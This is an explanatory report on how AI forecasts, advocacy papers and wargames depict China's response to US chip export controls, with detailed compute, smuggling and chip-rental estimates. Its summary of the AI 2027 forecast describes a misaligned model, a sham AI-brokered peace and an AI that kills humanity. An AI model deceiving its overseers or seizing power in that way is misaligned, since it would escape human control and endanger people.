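# How AI scenarios and wargames depict China's response to being denied AI chips

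## The chip controls and the scenarios that start from them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. This is a form of compute denial, which means deliberately limiting a rival's access to AI chips, to rented time on them, or to the tools that make them. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. US policymakers expect that with less compute, China will build weaker models and build them later.

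How China will respond to the chip controls over the long run is unknown, but people who write detailed forecasts or run wargames about advanced AI have had to choose specific responses. In their scenarios, China smuggles chips and rents them abroad. It puts its companies' chips into one state-led project, steals an American model, or continues from behind with the chips it has. In some scenarios it threatens Taiwan or cuts off trade, and in some it offers the United States a deal. All of them start from the actual policy on chip controls, which changed direction several times between 2022 and December 2026.

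### What the chips do and why a government can withhold them

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Developers need them for training, which sets the weights, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. They also need chips for experiments, since finding a better training method means testing many that turn out worse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, bases much of its argument on the claim that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so develop better methods. Inference matters just as much for the scenarios, because a country that steals a model's weights still needs enough chips to use the model widely.

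The most advanced chips come from a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from South Korean firms and the American firm Micron. China has no access to ASML's best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and according to Anthropic it cannot yet make that memory at scale. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so an American regulation can stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order.

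China makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance. The H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer the best chip on sale, but analysts still use it as the unit.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule, which required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded set levels of computing performance and chip-to-chip communication speed. Nvidia responded with versions that communicated slowly enough to fall below the limits. BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover those versions too, and Nvidia released an even weaker chip, the H20. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by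 the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

After that, the United States both tightened and loosened its controls. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and put certain model weights under export control. In April the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China by requiring a licence, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. By August it had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

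The H200 came next, a far stronger chip that developers use to train and run advanced models. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US eased its licensing policy to match in January 2026, with officials reviewing each application separately and attaching security conditions. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

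Not every licensed chip reached a Chinese data centre. House committee records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Some chips did arrive later. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped. Reuters adds that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) points out that American approval still stood, so this was a halt by the company and not a ban.

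### The rule of 16 November 2026

The day before Kress spoke, BIS had issued a rule restricting another route to AI chips, remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Washington had closed a related gap, covering Chinese firms' overseas units, in May 2026. Shortly before the new rule appeared, a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

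The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Commerce filed it on 16 November, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. Because of an executive order, the full text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean AI, not the AI far beyond human ability that forecasters call superintelligence.

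Its main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H100 counts for a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. Data centres that share work as a single network count together. Operators who already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

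Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren, a Shanghai designer, says it has already switched to domestic or in-house alternatives. The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

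Much was still unsettled in early December. BIS was taking comments until 19 January 2027. It had promised to judge data centre applications case by case, so the same text could work as a near-ban or a fairly loose filter. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the rule for adding linked sites together as points for industry to contest, and calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

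Beijing had not yet revealed how it would respond either. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and asked for talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes they left unresolved. The deadline for extending the two countries' trade truce is 10 January 2027, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

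### Forecasts, conditional scenarios, advocacy and exercises

The works that imagine China's response differ in what their authors assert. A forecast describes what its authors think likely, so events can count against it. A conditional scenario describes what would follow from an assumption, which its authors may well think improbable. An advocacy scenario recommends a policy, usually by contrasting a good future in which governments adopt it with a bad one in which they do not. An exercise prompt is the opening situation that organisers give to players, and it only has to be plausible enough to force hard decisions. A Chinese theft or blockade is therefore part of a prediction when it appears in a forecast, but it may be included in an exercise prompt only to start discussion.

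The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The team wanted to supply the concrete detail they found missing from discussions of superintelligence, and hoped that people who disagreed would publish rival accounts. They started from April 2025, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped the draft many times. They call much of the result guesswork and say their uncertainty grows substantially beyond 2026.

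The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its companies begin pooling their chips, staff and research in one project led by DeepCent. Most new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a state-backed and heavily secured data-centre site. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both sides move forces around Taiwan. By August AI does most of the research. OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs 25 times as fast as it would with people alone (a "progress multiplier" of 25), while China's multiplier is 10. Chinese overtures about arms control fail. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers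 intended. Researchers see warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks them in October. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. In November 2027 China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the President turns them down. Both countries arm under their AIs' guidance. In 2029 the AIs broker a sham peace based on a joint successor AI, which kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way, and the US concentrates its compute in one project and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI is misaligned but weaker. In the AI 2027 synopsis, the US wins that AI's cooperation by promising it resources in deep space.

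Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the race ending by following their method through. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to depict something more hopeful from roughly the same premises, and they warn that it is not a recommendation, so it is closer to a conditional scenario than the race ending is. The whole forecast predates the H200 licences and the November 2026 rule. In it, Washington tightens chip controls in August 2027.

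In a paper dated 14 May 2026, Anthropic openly urges policymakers to tighten the chip controls, speed up the adoption of AI in democracies, and disrupt distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It argues that if they do, the United States and its allies may lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If they leave the loopholes open, it expects Chinese companies to catch up and possibly pull ahead. China behaves in much the same way in both futures, taking whatever chips and model outputs it can get, but US policy lets it get more in the second. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs whose access it wants to cut, so it has a commercial stake in the policy alongside the safety and security reasons it gives. That does not make its facts wrong, but its account of what happens without tighter controls needs support from sources with no such stake.

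The research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, on 2 December 2026. It projects the ratio of American to Chinese compute up to 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, Trump bargains, and Chinese firms rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and roll back the H200 licences. Each scenario then branches depending on how well China scales up its own chip production. Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, partly because worry about Chinese retaliation keeps Washington from committing itself.

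They also trace the American dispute over controls to the question of whether AI that builds its own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or bring gradual gains. If the lead is decisive, a few months matter enormously, and the US can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. If the gains are gradual, the situation looks more like the one described by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, who argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and give up the leverage the US gets from China's dependence on American chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the lead would be decisive, which explains much of China's desperation in their scenario.

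RAND's "Day After AGI" games and Intelligence Rising are tabletop exercises, wargames in which people play decision-makers and talk through a scripted crisis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In the games run by RAND, an American policy research organisation, players act as senior US officials, so China's actions are part of the prompt they are given. In Intelligence Rising, developed by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, teams play governments and AI companies, and a team can choose China's moves. Both are mainly meant to give people practice at such decisions, and neither is a prediction.

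| Work | Type | What China does |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Forecast with two endings | Smuggles chips, pools them in the CDZ, steals weights, races on from behind, debates a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, seeks a treaty |
| Anthropic | Advocacy scenario | Exploits gaps in the controls, distils American models, races on close to the frontier |
| Rhodium Group | Conditional scenarios | Rents or smuggles American chips, builds up its own production, may retaliate |
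| RAND's "Day After AGI" | Exercise | Follows the organisers' prompt |
| Intelligence Rising | Exercise | Depends on the players |

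## How much compute the scenarios leave China

A China with nearly enough chips would have little reason to steal a model or threaten Taiwan, so its actions in each scenario depend on how severe the assumed shortage is. The United States has from 3 to 17 times as much compute as China, depending on the source and the year. The range is wide partly because forecasts differ and partly because the figures measure different things.

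### The arithmetic in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues give China 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, double the 1.5 million of a year earlier. They build the increase from three supplies:

- about 60,000 smuggled GB300s, a recent Nvidia product, worth 450,000 H100-equivalents
- 2 million of Huawei's 910C chips, worth 800,000
- about a million legally imported chips of weaker designs, such as the H20, worth 250,000

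On these figures, one smuggled GB300 provides as much compute as nearly nineteen Huawei chips, so a modest change in smuggling can affect China's total compute as much as a large change in factory output.

The 3 million amounts to 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 25 million. China's share is also less useful than its size suggests, because its engineers have to link more chips, of lower quality and several different makes, often without Nvidia's software. In the story, China mostly overcomes this handicap within about a month of stealing Agent-2, by using the model to work on the problem.

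By February 2027 the CDZ holds 2 million H100-equivalents. The forecast puts this at 40 per cent of China's total, so the country has about 5 million. OpenBrain has twice as much as the CDZ. In August 2027 China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, OpenBrain 20 per cent, and all American companies together 70 per cent. China therefore has a seventh of the American total but half as much as OpenBrain, its main rival. The race stays close in the story because China pools its chips and the American companies do not, so the gap with OpenBrain matters more than the gap with the United States as a whole.

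Many readers thought this underrated China. The AI Futures Project replied in a follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the chips suitable for advanced AI, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, even with smuggling continuing at the same rate and Chinese factories expanding. It also estimated that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cited reports that those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025.

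The export controls seem to explain only part of the shortage. If Chinese companies spend a quarter as much and pay 1.6 times the price, they get about a sixth of the compute. Even at the same price, they would get only a quarter. Some of that low spending must result from the controls, since companies cannot buy chips that nobody will sell them. But Chinese labs also have less revenue and capital than American ones, so even a scenario in which Washington lifted every control would start with China behind in compute.

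The essay also considers the two advantages readers most often credit to China, talent and electricity. In the team's own model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in excellent researchers speeds up progress only 25 times, because the researchers run out of chips on which to test their ideas. If that is right, having two to four times as many good researchers as the United States would barely help China, but nobody can yet check the model against a real case. On electricity, the team argues that a data centre needs power only once it has chips to run, and it expects the United States to find enough power through 2028.

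Satellite images support the view that a shortage of chips, rather than power, holds China back. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028, despite China's abundant energy.

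### Why the published ratios differ

Anthropic quotes one study's estimate that if the United States further restricts China's access to American chips, it will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations publishes the same percentages, based on the generous assumption that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's percentage halves even though its chip production doubles, because Nvidia's total output grows faster.

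In one of Rhodium Group's two scenarios, Trump bargains with Beijing, and the United States has 7 times as much compute as China in 2027 and 5 or 3 times as much by 2030. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly, and the US lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is either 17 times or 5 times, depending on how quickly China expands its own chipmaking.

| Source | US advantage | What the ratio compares |
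|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, August 2027 | 7 times | The world shares of American companies and of China |
| Anthropic | About 11 times | Compute the US can use and compute China's AI sector can use, after tighter controls |
| Rhodium Group, 2027 | 7 or 12 times | Chips installed in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | About 25 times | One year's output from Nvidia and from Huawei |

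A ratio of annual output nearly always looks worse for China than a ratio of stocks. Huawei is only one of China's suppliers, and the stock includes chips from earlier years, including many that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia. A country can therefore make 4 per cent as many H100-equivalents as Nvidia in a year and still have access to more than 10 per cent of the world's total. The output ratio is useful for judging how China would fare if it lost all foreign supply and had to rely on its own production.

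The estimates also cover different locations. Rhodium Group counts whatever compute Chinese firms can get, including chips they rent in other countries. The mid-2026 total in *AI 2027* covers only chips inside China. A data centre that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would therefore add to Rhodium's figure but not to the one in *AI 2027*.

Even the H100-equivalent is an imprecise unit. Kokotajlo and colleagues count a Huawei 910C as 0.4 of an H100, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part investigation by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts it as about 0.77. The same 2 million chips therefore come to 800,000 H100-equivalents by one method and 1.5 million by the other. Both methods rate chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic, which suits training better than inference. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, yet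 ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving a finished model because it moves data in and out of memory faster. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how many users China can serve. It may also overstate how well China can train models, because Huawei's software is immature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

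### What China had by late 2026

No government publishes a count, so the estimates come from outsiders adding up company reports, trade data, court cases and guesses. For the first part of the ChinaTalk investigation, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, with figures that run mostly to the end of 2025. ChinaTalk arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the truth lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million:

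| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Huawei's chips make up only about a quarter of the total. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from smuggled and rented chips, the two supplies with the fewest public records. Zakaria raised the estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case, in which executives at the server maker Supermicro allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

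In the second part, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train and run the models it has, and ChinaTalk again reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Corvino says this method is less precise than counting chips and involves more guesswork, so two estimates this rough could easily have matched by luck.

Later evidence points to more smuggling than Zakaria found. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. It doesn't give a figure in H100-equivalents, but at the density of the data centres in *AI 2027*, 1 to 1.25 million per gigawatt, the chips would come to 1.5 to 1.9 million. That is above the middle of Epoch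 AI's range, though it also covers most of 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells the underlying data, and they base part of their case on public customs statistics.

In December 2026, China has roughly 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents inside the country and about another million rented abroad. The domestic total combines Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and an estimate of smuggled chips. That estimate is either Epoch AI's central one for 2025 or the higher figure implied by the 1.5 gigawatts. The total is probably a little low because it leaves out the H200s that Nvidia shipped under licence and whatever Huawei's Chinese competitors made in 2026.

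Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in early 2025 that China's total would be 3 million in mid-2026 and about 5 million in February 2027. The mid-2026 figure now looks slightly high if it covers only chips inside China, and close to right if it includes rented ones. That is a good result for a forecast made more than a year ahead in a secretive market.

The forecast was less accurate about where the chips would come from. Its breakdown has no entry for rented chips, which are the largest single source according to ChinaTalk. It predicted 2 million Huawei chips in the year to mid-2026, whereas Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for all of 2025 and 1.5 million for all of 2026. It also did not predict that Washington would license the H200. Washington had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. If all of them had been delivered and most had been H200s, they would have given China about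 as much compute as a year of Huawei's production.

China's share of the world total is also lower than in the forecast. According to ChinaTalk, the leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents in all. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026, which would bring the world total to at least 43 million. China's 4 or 5 million would be about a tenth of that, and less once Google's and Amazon's new chips are included. The share is lower because other countries got more chips than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, while China got roughly the number they forecast.

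### How many chips China can make

Until recently, most discussion of Chinese chipmaking focused on logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects its transistor density to remain roughly half of TSMC's through 2030. The lower density limits each chip's performance without limiting how many chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make millions of Huawei's logic dies a month using less than half of its advanced production lines.

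The tighter limit is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026, about 750,000 of them with slower, more ordinary memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024 or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 would depend on later smuggling. Only about 240,000, or one in six, would contain HBM made in China.

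Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than in 2026, while Nvidia made nearly 100 million. That would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, half the share that Anthropic cites for 2027. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories can supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent.

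But growth from this small base is fast. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers increase their HBM capacity eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a single year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia makes in 2028, but four to six times the compute ChinaTalk thinks all of China had at the start of 2026.

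The comparison with Nvidia and the comparison with China's own past suggest opposite conclusions about the controls. Huawei falls short of Nvidia even in the optimistic case, but it might meet Chinese companies' needs for training and running good models well enough that they could stop smuggling. Which comparison matters more depends on whether a country needs the most compute in the world or only a large amount, which is what the two sides in Washington disagree about when they argue over decisive leads.

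### How one policy can produce two different Chinas

Rhodium Group's four outcomes for 2030 become easier to compare if each ratio is turned over, to show Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute:

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Chinese chipmaking expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with Beijing | 20% (a gap of 5 times) | 33% (3 times) |
| Strict enforcement | 6% (17 times) | 20% (5 times) |

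Moving from strict enforcement to bargaining adds 13 or 14 percentage points, and so does moving from slow to quick expansion. By 2030, then, access to American chips and success in making Chinese ones are worth about the same to China. (This assumes that the United States itself has about the same amount of compute under both policies.)

In 2027, by contrast, strict enforcement doubles the gap, so about half of the compute available to Chinese firms depends on foreign chips that Washington could still cut off. Chinese memory makers cannot expand fast enough to replace them so soon. For the next year or two, access to foreign chips matters most, and rented chips are the largest part of it. The Russian outlet ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that China's rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents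 in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would be twice Huawei's entire output for 2026. The forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, which aims to stop this growth. How strictly officials apply that rule will probably affect China's compute in 2027 more than domestic production will.

After that, the effect of strict enforcement depends on Chinese memory makers. If they struggle, China in 2030 has 6 per cent as much compute as the United States and no legal way to get more, which is the position of the desperate China in the darker scenarios. If they succeed, it has 20 per cent, nearly all from its own factories. China would also have 20 per cent if Washington bargained and Chinese chipmaking went badly, but much of that compute would be American chips that a later president could withdraw. China could behave quite differently in these two 20 per cent cases,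 because only in the second would it have to fear the next change in American policy.

The two inputs may not be independent. If Jensen Huang is right about self-reliance, strict enforcement makes quick expansion more likely. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still stuck. Both can be partly right. A Chinese AI company that can buy H200s has less reason to put up with Huawei's software, and Epoch AI expects that software to improve as more companies are forced to use it. But demand for Chinese memory chips does not supply the machines needed to make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict controls on chipmaking equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s. On that view,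 the worst combination for Washington would be to block finished chips but allow sales of chipmaking tools, since this would give Chinese firms both a reason to build their own chips and the means to do it.

How desperate China becomes also depends on when advanced AI arrives. *AI 2027* puts its crisis in 2027, when strict enforcement would already have widened the gap to a factor of 12 and new Chinese memory factories would have had little time to help. If China's government believed that 2027 was the decisive year, it would have to find compute elsewhere or take some drastic step, even if its factories looked promising for 2030. The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI develops more slowly and the crucial period falls in the 2030s. Chinese leaders who expect slower progress can wait for their own chips.

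## Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

While Chinese chipmakers try to expand, China's AI companies still get a lot of American technology. They buy smuggled Nvidia chips, rent chips in other countries, and distil American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. Companies can do all of this on their own, without a change in Beijing's strategy, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for any other response in the scenarios.

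| Route | What it supplies | What it still requires | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Lasting possession of the newest chips | Middlemen abroad and up to twice the maker's price | Inspections, prosecutions, blacklisting of middlemen |
| Renting | Time on the newest chips without importing them | A foreign operator that is free to sign the contract | Licensing rules and checks on who the customer is |
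| Distillation | Answers from stronger models, for use as training data | Access to those models, and chips to train on | Blocking the accounts, or keeping the best models private |

### The three routes in the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, smuggling matters, but rented chips and distillation hardly do. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect smuggled chips to provide 15 per cent of China's compute in mid-2026, when DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies later take algorithmic secrets and then the weights of Agent-2, but DeepCent does not catch up by distilling OpenBrain's models. As late as April 2027, the only distillation in the story is a technique that OpenBrain uses on its own AI.

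OpenBrain's secrecy may explain the omission, because a rival can distil only a model it can query, and OpenBrain never puts Agent-2 on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly limited Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to selected partners. If the leading companies kept all their best models private, China would gain much less from distillation and have more reason to steal the models.

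Smuggling, rented chips and distillation are all central to Anthropic's scenarios. In the second, set in 2028, Chinese chip factories are still weak, but Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese labs got this close by distilling American models, renting chips overseas and using American AI to speed up their own research. Washington has also loosened its chip controls and poorly enforced its controls on chipmaking tools. Because smuggled, rented and licensed American chips meet much of the demand inside China, Huawei and Alibaba can export older chips and build cheap data centres across the developing world. China's military hackers use the new models to break into infrastructure in most countries.

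The first scenario assumes that Washington has largely closed the routes, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American labs release in 2028.

These two futures leave out many intermediate cases, such as the United States closing only one route, or closing all three too late. Anthropic gives no calculation for its predicted lead of 12 to 24 months. It put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, when all three routes were open, so it is in effect predicting that closing them would add something like a year. That could be right, but it depends on how much each route supplies and whether the United States can close it.

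### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The researchers used two methods. On the supply side, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. On the demand side, they counted the sellers in China, where it is legal to sell chips that the United States has banned, and multiplied by how many chips a seller sells in a year, which gave about 700,000.

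The two results are close, but each is very uncertain. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a central guess of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Publicly recorded cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to the indictment, the servers went to an intermediary that had no room to store or use so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. But prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, shipped in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of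 the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived there.

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal in November 2026, is less direct. Megaspeed rents out computing capacity and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

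American officials had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau, and that the pause delayed a blacklisting for months. Then Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The listing bars American suppliers from selling to Megaspeed without a licence. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang a few hours before the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

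The listing covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and officials will presume that licence applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

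The affair suggests that American enforcement was slow, since more than two years passed between the start of the inquiry and the listing, and it took a scandal to speed up the process. It does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Smuggling is already illegal, so new rules matter less here than inspectors who can locate the chips.

Nanos and colleagues support their estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips with trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia as Taiwanese, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia, so the gap shows that many servers arrive through third countries. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of these contain AI chips because the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on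 average, far more than an ordinary server. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many in one year as Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025 together. That figure is probably too high, because the customs category it is based on includes ordinary servers. The statistics also don't show which buyers had licences. Nvidia was selling H200s to China legally in the same year, though those went through the United States. A mismatch this large is still hard to explain without a lot of smuggling, though Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public figures "infallible".

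Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The increase was partly due to Washington's ban on H20 sales in April 2025. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally in the next three months, and demand seemed to fall once the ban ended. This is a problem for Anthropic's first scenario, because if Washington closes the legal routes first, smuggling becomes more profitable and some of the compute it meant to deny will still reach China.

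### Rented chips

Renting chips was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, and it was easier to expand than buying them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, notes that H200 licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while renting had no limit and also gave access to Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips.

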